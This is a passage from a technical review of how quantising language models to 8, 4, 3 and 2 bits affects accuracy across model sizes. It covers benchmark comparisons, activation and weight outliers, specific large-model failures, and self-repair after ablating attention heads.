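At 4 bits, where the damage began depended on the model. Llama and Mistral lost much of their accuracy as soon as the first few layers were in 4 bits, while Qwen and Gemma lost it gradually over all layers. Keeping Llama's first two layers in 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight, recovered 67.9 per cent of the facts that the 4-bit copy had got wrong. Amplifying the output of the layer with the most confident prediction raised this to 75.2 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the repair, because the test used only facts that one particular 4-bit copy had missed, and almost any change in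 the rounding would correct some near misses. AWQ at 4 bits, with no repair, answered 28.2 per cent of these facts correctly. It missed the other 72 per cent, which is consistent with the finding that different methods tend to fail on the same inputs.

The same kind of protection did not rescue the 2-bit models, and neither did EoRA, a method that adds small correction matrices without retraining. This helps explain why size offers so little protection at that precision, since low gain is of little use if the layers no longer carry out the right computation. In their later comparison of Qwen3 models, Zhou and colleagues found that even the 14B model kept less than a tenth of its above-chance score at 2 bits. However, the four models in the study of the two failure modes all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether a much larger model would collapse only at a lower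 precision.

The boundary between a blurred signal and a collapse does not lie at a fixed number of bits, and a model can lose most of a skill before reaching it. At 3 bits, the main directions of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states partly recovered in the deeper layers, so Zhou and colleagues count the damage as a blurred signal. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, still fell from 63.4 to 49.1 per cent, and its score on the multi-step mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 56.8 to 10.2 per cent.

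## Benchmark comparisons of small and large models

The measurements inside the Qwen3 models suggest that larger models generally add less error in each layer and amplify it less. Test scores show whether their answers also degrade less. Studies usually quantise several sizes of one model family with the same method, then compare each quantised model with its original.

### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

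Zhou and colleagues did this with GPTQ on five Qwen3 models and nine tests. Their results are percentages of each original model's above-chance score.

| Weights | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 bits | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 bits | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 bits | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

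At 8 bits, no model shows a measurable loss. At 4 bits, the two smallest models lose a lot and the others lose little. At 3 bits, retention rises with each increase in model size, most steeply on tests of knowledge, where it is 15.5 per cent in the smallest model and 83.6 per cent in the largest. At 2 bits, all five models collapse, and the differences between them mean very little.

The advantage of size also depends on how good the rounding is. Zhou and colleagues compared four rounding methods at 3 bits on two pairs of models. They used eleven tests for this comparison, so the GPTQ figures for Qwen3 differ slightly from those above.

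| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 60.0 | 75.7 | 37.9 | 64.0 |
| AWQ | 72.6 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| GPTQ | 81.6 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 90.8 |
| SpQR | 89.2 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 94.5 |

The larger model keeps more in every case, but in Qwen3 its lead shrinks from 26 points with round-to-nearest to 3 with SpQR. A study will therefore find a larger size effect if it uses a cruder method. At 4 bits, where there is less damage, the order can reverse. With AWQ, Llama-2-7B kept 92.8 per cent and Llama-2-13B kept 90.1 per cent.

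The pattern at 3 bits seems to continue above 14 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues cite results in which 3-bit GPTQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five tests from 73.7 to 59.2 per cent, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's only from 79.0 to 77.0 per cent.

### From 1 to 405 billion parameters

In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of sizes, with 12 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. They used 13 datasets and quantised the models with GPTQ, AWQ, FP8 and SmoothQuant, a method that makes activations easier to round by shifting some of the difficulty onto the weights. Twelve of the datasets come from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Version 1 has six older tests, including school mathematics and MMLU, and version 2 has six harder ones, with scores corrected for guessing. The 4-bit AWQ results are the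 easiest to compare across sizes, because Lee and colleagues used three different programs for GPTQ.

| Model | Version 1, original | Change at 4 bits | Version 2, original | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.81 | −5.72 | 11.63 | −2.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.45 | −1.69 | 20.40 | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.23 | −1.81 | 22.98 | −2.06 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.76 | −0.06 | 40.64 | −0.25 |
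| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.89 | +0.31 | 47.70 | −5.04 |

The 1B model clearly loses the most on version 1, and the 70B model loses almost nothing on either version. The 405B model's drop on version 2 comes almost entirely from one test, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. Its IFEval score fell from 76.2 to 47.5 with AWQ, but only to 72.9 with GPTQ. The 405B baseline is also somewhat doubtful. Lee and colleagues write that they did not measure the original model's accuracy because the runs took too long, yet their tables contain scores for it.

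Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) did measure that baseline in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*. They ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 in three formats. They report each quantised model's score as a percentage of the original model's.

| Format | Leaderboard | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integer weights (W4A16) | Version 1 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
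| | Version 2 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| 8-bit integers (W8A8) | Version 1 | 100.3 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| | Version 2 | 101.5 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| 8-bit floating point (W8A8) | Version 1 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100.1 |
| | Version 2 | 101.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

With 4-bit weights, larger models keep more of their original score on both versions of the benchmark. With 8-bit integer weights and activations, larger models keep less on version 1, though only by a point. Kurtić and colleagues take this as a sign that integer activations are harder to handle in large models.

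The FP8 copy of the 8B model appears to recover 101.2 per cent of the original's score because of a chance gain on GPQA, one of the version 2 tests. After correction for guessing, the original scored 3.7 out of 100 on GPQA and the copy scored 5.7. This 2-point gain is as large as the net gain over all six tests. The quantisation recipe also changed with model size. For 8-bit integers, random tokens were good enough as calibration data for the 8B model, but the larger models needed better text, and the 70B model also needed SmoothQuant. The table therefore compares well-tuned copies of each model, and applying the 8B recipe to the 70B model would have caused a larger loss.

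Tuning also explains the largest disagreement between the two studies. Lee and colleagues found that the 405B model, quantised to 8 bits with SmoothQuant, scored more than 10 points below its FP8 copy on version 2. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points with their own 8-bit integer recipe. The large loss was avoidable, so it is poor evidence that models this large are inherently sensitive to quantisation.

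Quantisation also changed the wording of the larger models' answers less. Kurtić and colleagues gave each original model and its quantised copies the same prompts and measured the word overlap between their answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.62 for the 8B model and about 0.70 for the two larger ones.

Model size has a steeper effect when the comparison starts with smaller models. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, quantised Qwen2.5 models with GPTQ and tested them on 14 simple tasks such as adding, sorting and finding a median. They generated 42,000 new problems for each model, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

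| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Share of score kept at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.31 | 21.29 | 12.77 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.03 | 43.67 | 39.42 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.75 | 48.65 | 41.94 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.90 | 73.08 | 72.67 | 99.7% |

The 0.5B model lost 8.5 points, and the 32B model lost 0.2. The two models in between kept the same share of their original scores, although one is twice the size of the other. The 8-bit copy of the 3B model scored almost 3 points more than the original, so differences of a few points are not reliable here either.

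Reasoning models show a similar pattern. Kurtić and colleagues tested models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model, averaging scores over 20 answers to each question on two mathematics tests and one science test. With 4-bit weights, the versions based on Qwen kept 93.5 per cent of their score at 1.5B, 98.3 at 7B, 99.0 at 14B and 99.5 at 32B. The versions based on Llama kept 97.2 per cent at 8B and 98.3 at 70B. Larger models therefore kept more of their score within each family, but the 70B Llama kept the same share as the 7B Qwen.

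### Mixture-of-experts models and very large models

There is much less evidence on mixture-of-experts models. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, fell from 95.1 to 94.1 per cent accuracy at 4 bits. Llama-3.1-70B, which uses all its parameters, fell from 95.3 to 92.1. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tests at 4 bits, while Qwen3-4B dropped sharply on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Large and small models lost more at 3 bits.

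Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3B parameters per token, degraded more like a large model than a 3B one. This suggests that the damage depends more on the total number of parameters than on the number used per token. The evidence is weak, though, because none of these comparisons varied the number used per token while keeping the training the same.

The Finnish study also found that two 70B models failed badly at 8 bits. One of them, DeepSeek's R1 version of Llama-70B, fell from 94.8 to 11.2 per cent. Kurtić and colleagues' 8-bit integer copy of the same model kept 99.7 per cent of its score on the reasoning tests, so the quantisation scheme or the software is a more likely cause than the model's size.

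Both large comparisons include only one model above 100 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-405B. Its results may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models of similar size.

### How the choice of measure affects the answer

Larger models usually start from higher scores, so they have more points to lose. This can change the ranking. On version 2 of the leaderboard, Lee and colleagues' 4-bit GPTQ results for two models were:

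| Model | Original | 4 bits | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.40 | 18.19 | 2.21 | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.20 | 40.88 | 2.32 | 94.6% |

The 70B model lost slightly more points than the 3B model, but the 3B model lost twice as large a share of its original score. Points lost are the better guide to how many extra mistakes a user will see. Most claims about robustness and size are about how much of a model's ability survived, and the share of the score it kept is a better guide to that.

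The same thing happens at lower precision. Davidsson and Nugues (2026), in *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, tested eight models in the GGUF formats of llama.cpp. Llama 3 8B scored 36.0 per cent with its best copy and 26.4 with its 2-bit copy, while Llama 3 70B scored 51.1 and 41.9. They lost almost the same number of points, but this was 27 per cent of the smaller model's score and 18 per cent of the larger one's. Neither collapsed as the Qwen3 models did, probably in part because these "2-bit" files store sensitive weights in more bits. Judging by their sizes, the files average about 3 bits per weight.

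Comparing points lost is especially misleading when quantisation reduces models to near-chance accuracy. They all end up with similar scores, so the model that started highest loses the most points. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, two designs with 730 million parameters both dropped to an average accuracy of about 35 per cent when their activations were quantised to 6 or 4 bits. The difference between their losses therefore mostly reflects their different starting scores.

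Easy tests can hide the damage from quantisation. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) found that Qwen2.5-14B scored 94.3 per cent at 16 bits and 94.7 per cent at 4 bits on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On sorting lists of numbers, which the model found harder, its score fell from 74.6 to 69.6 per cent. Large models score close to the maximum on many older tests, so comparisons that rely on those tests can make them look more robust than they are.

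Differences in training are harder to correct for. After 3-bit round-to-nearest quantisation, Llama-3-8B kept 39.3 per cent of its above-chance score in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, while the older and slightly smaller Llama-2-7B kept 60.0 per cent. In the tests by Davidsson and Nugues, the perplexity of Phi-3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters, rose from 4.6 to 57.1 at 2 bits, while Mistral 7B's rose only from 6.2 to 7.0. Pooling models from different families can therefore produce an apparent effect of size or hide a real one.

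Comparing models within one family reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) examines the OLMo2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters and a consistent training method. However, the developers averaged weights from several training runs to produce the three larger models, and used a single run for the 1B model. In another model, SmolLM3, the averaged weights withstood 3-bit quantisation better than either of the two versions used to make them. Averaging could therefore explain some of the larger OLMo2 models' advantage.

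### A large model in few bits or a small one in many

Someone with a fixed amount of memory faces a different question. A large model may lose more than a small one and still give better answers, because it started out ahead. Let A be a model's original score above chance and r the retention of its quantised copy. The larger model wins if

r(large) · A(large) > r(small) · A(small)

so its original must be better by a factor of at least r(small) / r(large). The Qwen3 results of Zhou and colleagues give a rough idea of this factor. The memory figures below count only the weights and leave out the scales.

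| Larger model | Smaller model | How much better the larger original must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4B in 4 bits (2 GB) | 1.7B in 8 bits (1.7 GB) | 6% |
| 8B in 4 bits (4 GB) | 4B in 8 bits (4 GB) | 4% |
| 14B in 4 bits (7 GB) | 8B in 8 bits (8 GB) | 2% |
| 14B in 2 bits (3.5 GB) | 4B in 8 bits (4 GB) | about 12 times |

At 4 bits, the larger model needs only a small head start. At 2 bits with GPTQ, no realistic head start is enough.

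In direct comparisons, larger models quantised to 4 bits mostly beat smaller unquantised models that take up more space. Srivastava, Cao and Wang found that Qwen2.5-14B at 4 bits (9.4 GB on disk) beat the original Qwen2.5-7B (15 GB) on all their main tests, including sorting, where it scored 69.6 per cent against 57.7. Lee and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B at 4 bits (6.5 GB) beat the original Llama-2-7B (14 GB) on most tests. The exceptions were IFEval and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The original 13B model also scored lower than the 7B model on TruthfulQA, so quantisation did not cause that exception.

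Comparing a quantised large model with a 16-bit small one unfairly favours the large model, since the small model could usually be quantised to 8 bits with almost no loss of quality. Lee and colleagues' figures allow a fairer comparison between Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit AWQ, which needs 4 GB, and Llama-3.2-3B in FP8, which needs 3 GB. The 8B model led by 67.4 to 61.1 on version 1 of the leaderboard, but only by 20.9 to 20.2 on version 2.

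The larger model does not always score higher, even at 4 bits. In the arithmetic tests of Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits scored 41.9 per cent, while Qwen2.5-1.5B at 8 bits, whose weights take up the same memory, scored 43.7. Before quantisation, the 3B model scored less than 3 points higher than the 1.5B, and quantising it to 4 bits lowered its score by more than that. The smaller model also needs less computation per token, so it processes long prompts faster.

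Near 3 bits per weight, the choice between a large model and a less compressed small one becomes close. Gemma 2 27B takes up 10.4 GB in llama.cpp's 2-bit format, and Gemma 2 9B takes up 9.8 GB at 8 bits. Davidsson and Nugues measured an average accuracy of 42.9 per cent for the larger model and about 42 per cent for the smaller. They warn against comparing scores between models, and the 9B model's prompts gave it an advantage by including more worked examples. The smaller model had lower perplexity on the same Wikipedia text, at 8.8 against 9.2.

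## Extreme values, and cases in which larger models lost more

The belief that large models are harder to quantise comes mainly from findings about outliers, which are numbers far larger than their neighbours. In 2022, researchers found that outliers spread through the activations of larger models and made the standard 8-bit methods of the time fail. Since then, several large models have degraded badly in settings that did little harm to smaller ones. Most of the comparisons in the previous section rounded only the weights, so they are a weak test of this belief.

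### How one large value stretches the grid

Suppose six numbers share a 4-bit grid and the largest is 0.7. The scale is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. Adding a seventh number, 7.0, raises the scale to 7.0 / 7 = 1.0 and makes the grid ten times as coarse.

| Value | Read back without the outlier | Read back with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 1 |
| −0.42 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −0.23 | −0.2 | 0 |
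| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.00 | – | 7 |

The outlier itself survives exactly, but five of the six smaller numbers become zero. Their signal-to-noise ratio falls from 23.9 to 2.8 decibels.

In general, if M is the largest absolute value in a group, round-to-nearest with b bits turns every number smaller than

M / (2 · (2^(b−1) − 1))

into zero. The threshold is M/14 at 4 bits and M/254 at 8 bits. An 8-bit grid can therefore cope with an outlier ten times as large as its neighbours, but not with one several hundred times as large.

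Smaller groups limit this damage in the weights. Activations are harder to quantise. Their outliers tend to be in the same few channels for almost every token, so giving each token its own scale does not help much. Giving each channel its own scale would help, but a matrix multiplication sums products across channels, so scales that differ between channels cannot be applied once at the end. Later methods avoid this problem by rotating or rescaling the channels before rounding.

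Even with NVFP4's small blocks, a few extreme activations can dominate their block's scale and increase the error of the other values in it, according to *OCGQuant* (2026). The paper proposes a way of regrouping channels for this format.

### The 8-bit failures of 2022

In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues quantised the weights and activations of five Meta models to 8 bits and measured the models' perplexity on web text.

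| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 bits | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8 bits, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8 bits, one scale per token and per output | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With either of the two plain methods, the 13B model was worse than the 6.7B model after quantisation, although it was better before. This is the best-known evidence that quantisation gets harder with size. But the smallest model lost more than the largest, so the loss did not grow with size across the whole range. When each matrix had one scale, it did grow from 1.3B to 13B.

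Dettmers and colleagues traced the failures to outlier channels. They counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in a quarter of the layers and at 6 per cent of token positions. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with such outliers rose from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of token positions from 35 to 75 per cent. A 6.7B model had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in only six channels.

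Setting these channels to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1 per cent, so a quantiser cannot simply cut the outliers off. LLM.int8() instead multiplies the outlier channels in 16 bits and everything else, more than 99.9 per cent of the values, in 8 bits, and then adds the results. This restored the 13B model's full-precision perplexity and preserved the test scores of models with up to 175 billion parameters. Splitting the multiplication this way can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

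In these results, however, the number of outlier channels rose steadily as the original models' perplexity fell, but did not rise steadily with their parameter count. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, and so also on the amount and quality of its training data.

### Two families with opposite results

OPT and BLOOM are two families of openly available models from 2022. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2024) quantised either the activations or the weights of these models in *Exploring Post-training Quantization in LLMs from Comprehensive Study to Low Rank Compensation*, which shows separately how model size affects the damage from each. The figures below are average perplexities over three collections of text, and the increases were measured with an offset grid.

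| Model | Original perplexity | Increase with 8-bit activations | Increase with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 11.90 | 0.72 | 1.54 |
| OPT-13B | 11.22 | 4.14 | 0.87 |
| OPT-30B | 10.70 | 12.87 | 0.82 |
| OPT-66B | 10.33 | 551.02 | 21.19 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 20.43 | 0.09 | 2.04 |
| BLOOM-3B | 17.58 | 0.07 | 1.43 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 14.96 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| BLOOM-176B | 10.90 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

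Larger models lost less with 4-bit weights, except for OPT-66B, but in both model families they generally lost more with 8-bit activations. The effect of model size therefore depends on whether weights or activations are rounded. Yao and colleagues attribute the activation result to the wider hidden states of larger models, which cover a wider range of values.

Losses varied far more between the OPT and BLOOM families than between sizes of BLOOM. With 8-bit activations, BLOOM-176B lost as much as OPT-6.7B, which has one twenty-sixth as many parameters, while OPT-30B and OPT-66B lost much more than either. OPT-66B also failed with 4-bit weights, which suggests a defect in that particular model. Yao and colleagues mention two possible reasons: many neurons in its early layers never activate, and the normalisation layers in most OPT models seem not to have been trained properly, since their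 weights are all ones and their biases all zeros.

### Outliers as a result of training choices

OPT and BLOOM differ in data, architecture and training, so comparing them cannot identify the cause. For *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained their own 6-billion-parameter models, keeping the architecture fixed and changing one training choice at a time. They then quantised weights and activations to 8 bits with the same simple method that had failed on OPT, which uses one scale per token for activations and one per output for weights.

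Four choices mattered:

- **Weight decay**, which pulls weights towards zero during training. With a strong setting of 0.1, quantisation cost 0.09 per cent of the average score; with a weak setting of 0.001, it cost 1.36 per cent.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random neurons during training. More dropout led to larger losses.
- **Gradient clipping**, which limits the size of each training step. It reduced the loss when weight decay was weak.
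- **The 16-bit format used in training.** Models trained in fp16 lost more than models trained in bf16, which covers a much wider range of magnitudes.

The last result is consistent with the two older model families, since BLOOM-176B was trained in bf16 and OPT-175B in fp16. Ahmadian and colleagues then used the best settings to train models of 410 million to 52 billion parameters. The 52B model lost only about 0.26 per cent of its score over eight tasks.

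This is strong evidence that large size does not in itself make 8-bit quantisation fail, because the robust 52B model is a counterexample. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in OPT, because the effects of weight decay were small and the test runs stopped after 75,000 steps, when the loss from quantisation was still growing. The experiment tested only 8-bit quantisation, so it does not show whether the same settings would protect a large model with 4-bit activations.

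### Outliers in current models

Models released since then still have outliers, and these still tend to grow with model size within a family. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 models and recorded the largest activation in each. In Qwen2.5, this maximum rose from 7,968 at 1.5B to 13,248 at 7B and 30,848 at 32B, but in Gemma 2 it was lower at 9B than at 2B.

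The differences between families were much larger. Gemma 3 4B reached at least 245,760, eight times the peak of Qwen2.5-32B, and Gemma 3 27B reached 696,320. Peaks rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but fell sharply in Qwen3.5. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of what language models represent about words, also found a much higher peak activation in a smaller model. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, while Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model reached 30 to 40.

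Mixture-of-experts models had far lower peak activations than ordinary models of similar total size. The largest activation was 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 35,328 in Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3.5, the 35B mixture-of-experts model peaked at 132, one fourteenth of the peak in the ordinary 27B model. The architecture may not be the cause, since there are only two such pairs and the models may also have been trained differently.

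A high peak makes quantisation riskier, but does not determine how much accuracy a model loses. When Chen, Tian and colleagues rounded activations to 8 bits with one scale for a whole matrix, models with higher peaks tended to have lower signal-to-noise ratios. Other schemes are less sensitive to a single peak. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.97 between a layer's quantisation error and how much its channels vary in magnitude, after leaving out a few layers. In two of the omitted layers, massive outliers occurred in only a few tokens, so total error was lower than the variation between channels would suggest.

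This also explains how Qwen3's larger models can have larger activation outliers and still lose less in the benchmarks. GPTQ rounded only the weights in those tests, so the activation outliers did not make the rounding coarser.

Outliers may even make a model more stable in other ways. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that outliers move hidden states away from the points at which neurons switch on or off, so that a small disturbance changes less of the computation. When they set the six largest activations of the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M to zero, its accuracy fell from 41.2 to 21.1 per cent, and deliberately chosen disturbances changed more of its predictions. Removing six random activations had little effect. The disturbances were not rounding errors, so it is still unclear whether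 outliers also protect a model against quantisation.

### Llama-3-70B and its extreme weights

One large model that fails is enough to show that size does not guarantee protection from quantisation damage. Attributing the failure to size also requires evidence that smaller models trained and quantised in the same way do not fail, and ideally that the same pattern appears in other model families.

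Llama-3-70B meets only part of this standard. Qin (2024), in *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization*, quantised it to W8A8 with one scale for each row of a weight matrix, and its average accuracy on eight tests fell to 45.4 per cent. Llama-3-8B lost very little under the same scheme, but so did Llama-2-70B, Qwen2-72B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, so size alone does not explain the drop.

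The weights caused the loss, since accuracy fell just as clearly when the activations stayed at 16 bits. In one matrix of the first layer, the largest weight was 93, compared with 0.05 in Llama-3-8B and 0.07 in Llama-2-70B. A weight of 93 makes the step of an 8-bit grid 93 / 127 = 0.73, so every weight in that row smaller than 0.37 in magnitude becomes zero. If the other weights in the row are of the usual size, they all become zero. The extreme weights also lined up at the same input positions, so they affected many rows at once.

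Qin found such weights in only three of the model's 80 layers. Using groups of 1,024 weights in 15 of its 560 matrices, or 2.7 per cent, raised accuracy to 73.4 per cent, about the same as the original model's. Llama-3.1-70B had the same flaw, but Llama-3.1-405B had no comparable outliers in its weights. Qin did not test the 405B model's accuracy. The origin of the extreme weights is unknown.

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found that Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy with 8-bit weights even when its activations stayed at 16 bits. This casts doubt on the suggestion by Kurtić and colleagues that integer activations are harder to handle in large models. Extreme weights are a more likely explanation for the loss, at least in the 70B model.

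### Llama-3.1-70B under NF4

Mekala and colleagues also found the most severe recent failure of a large model. They tested five models with NF4, a 4-bit format for weights with unevenly spaced levels. NF4 needs no calibration data and is the default 4-bit option in widely used software. In one of their tests, ONERULER, a model must find a fact hidden in a long text, or recognise that it is missing, in 26 languages. With texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell by 59 percentage points, while Qwen-2.5-72B's rose by 0.6.

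Averaged over the tasks, Llama-3.1-70B lost 32 points under NF4, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.6. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the Qwen model of about the same size as the larger Llama had no similar loss. The extreme weights that Qin found in Llama-3.1-70B could be the reason, since they would stretch the grid even more at 4 bits, but Mekala and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

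In the same study, however, quantisation generally reduced the coherence of short stories more when smaller models wrote them. Averaged over the quantisation methods, Llama-3.1-8B lost 10 points (leaving out FP8, which lowered its score by only 0.5) and Llama-3.1-70B lost 4.5. Qwen-2.5 lost 6.8 points at 7B and 2 at 32B, and gained 0.7 at 72B. The effect of size can therefore depend on the task and the format, even for one pair of models.

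### GPT-OSS-20B on Bangla tests

*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) compared Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B with 8-bit copies on five Bangla tests. The two smaller models lost at most 2.5 points on any test, while the 20B model lost up to 31.6 points.

| Test | Expected from guessing | GPT-OSS-20B | 8-bit copy |
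|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 36.9% | 23.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 44.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 58.4% | 26.8% |
| PIQA | 50% | 64.1% | 49.7% |
| BoolQ | 50% | 53.9% | 50.9% |

The 8-bit copy scored close to chance on all five tests. The drop was small on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, but only because the original was barely better than guessing. These results are surprising because W8A16 usually reduces accuracy very little, and they suggest a faulty copy or a software problem.

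Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of model size from the effects of format and calibration. The smaller models used GPTQ, but the researchers describe the GPT-OSS copy as a GGUF file, and its calibration data is undocumented.

The two GPT-OSS models also differ in training. The copy that Hossain and colleagues list has the same name as groxaxo's *gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3-W8A16*, which groxaxo describes as a quantised version of ValiantLabs' *gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3*. ValiantLabs had trained that model further for science and reasoning. Groxaxo also lists LLM Compressor as the quantisation software and vLLM and transformers as compatible programs, which does not fit the GGUF label.

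The original was also not a true 16-bit baseline. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company had already quantised the expert weights, more than 90 per cent of the total, to 4.25 bits during the later stages of training. The Bangla experiment therefore compared a model with mostly 4-bit weights to an 8-bit copy of a differently trained model, so its result provides almost no evidence about whether larger models lose more.

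## An experiment in which larger models repaired less of the damage

Most of the large models that failed badly in earlier tests seem to have had faults of their own, such as the extreme weights in Llama-3-70B. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) offer a more general reason why large models might degrade more. In six models, they damaged the parts used for one simple task. The rest of the network made up for the loss in the small models, but for only a small part of it in the large ones. They conclude that compression that is nearly harmless in a small model can be harmful in a large one.

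### How networks make up for lost parts

When researchers switch off part of a language model, the output often changes less than expected, because later parts change what they contribute. This is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed it in *The Hydra Effect* after removing whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Each layer contains several heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

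A head's direct contribution is how much its output adds to the correct token's logit, which is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the network has then restored the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

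Some of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the hidden state, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone restores around 30 per cent of a head's contribution in many layers. They advise against setting a head's output to zero because this changes the length of the hidden state the most.

### Choosing Mary over John

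Gupta and colleagues used a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Retrieval heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit.

Other heads lower the logit of the same name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the suppression head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. This is useful because copying is often wrong. For example, after "All's fair in love and", suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely.

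Damaged retrieval heads support "Mary" less strongly, so the suppression heads subtract less, which offsets part of the loss. In GPT-2 Small, two suppression heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task.

The release of suppression does not depend on the network detecting damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed a signal in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, and found that the contributions of later components changed almost linearly. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads they could test followed this pattern, and all seven already opposed the signal in the undamaged model. A model with more suppression to release was therefore subtracting more before it was damaged. If the response is proportional, the partial damage caused by rounding should also release some suppression.

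### An account of the damage

Gupta and colleagues measured the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged between 3.95 and 5.05 in the six undamaged models, which corresponds to "Mary" being at least 50 times as likely as "John". They then split the effect of the damage into parts:

H = D − R − B − N

- **D** is the direct contribution that the damaged retrieval heads have lost.
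- **R** is the suppression released.
- **B** is the backup response, the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers.
- **N** is the effect of the final normalisation.
- **H** is the harm, the amount by which the margin falls.

The equation holds by construction, because N takes in whatever the component contributions leave out. The experiment shows how large each term is.

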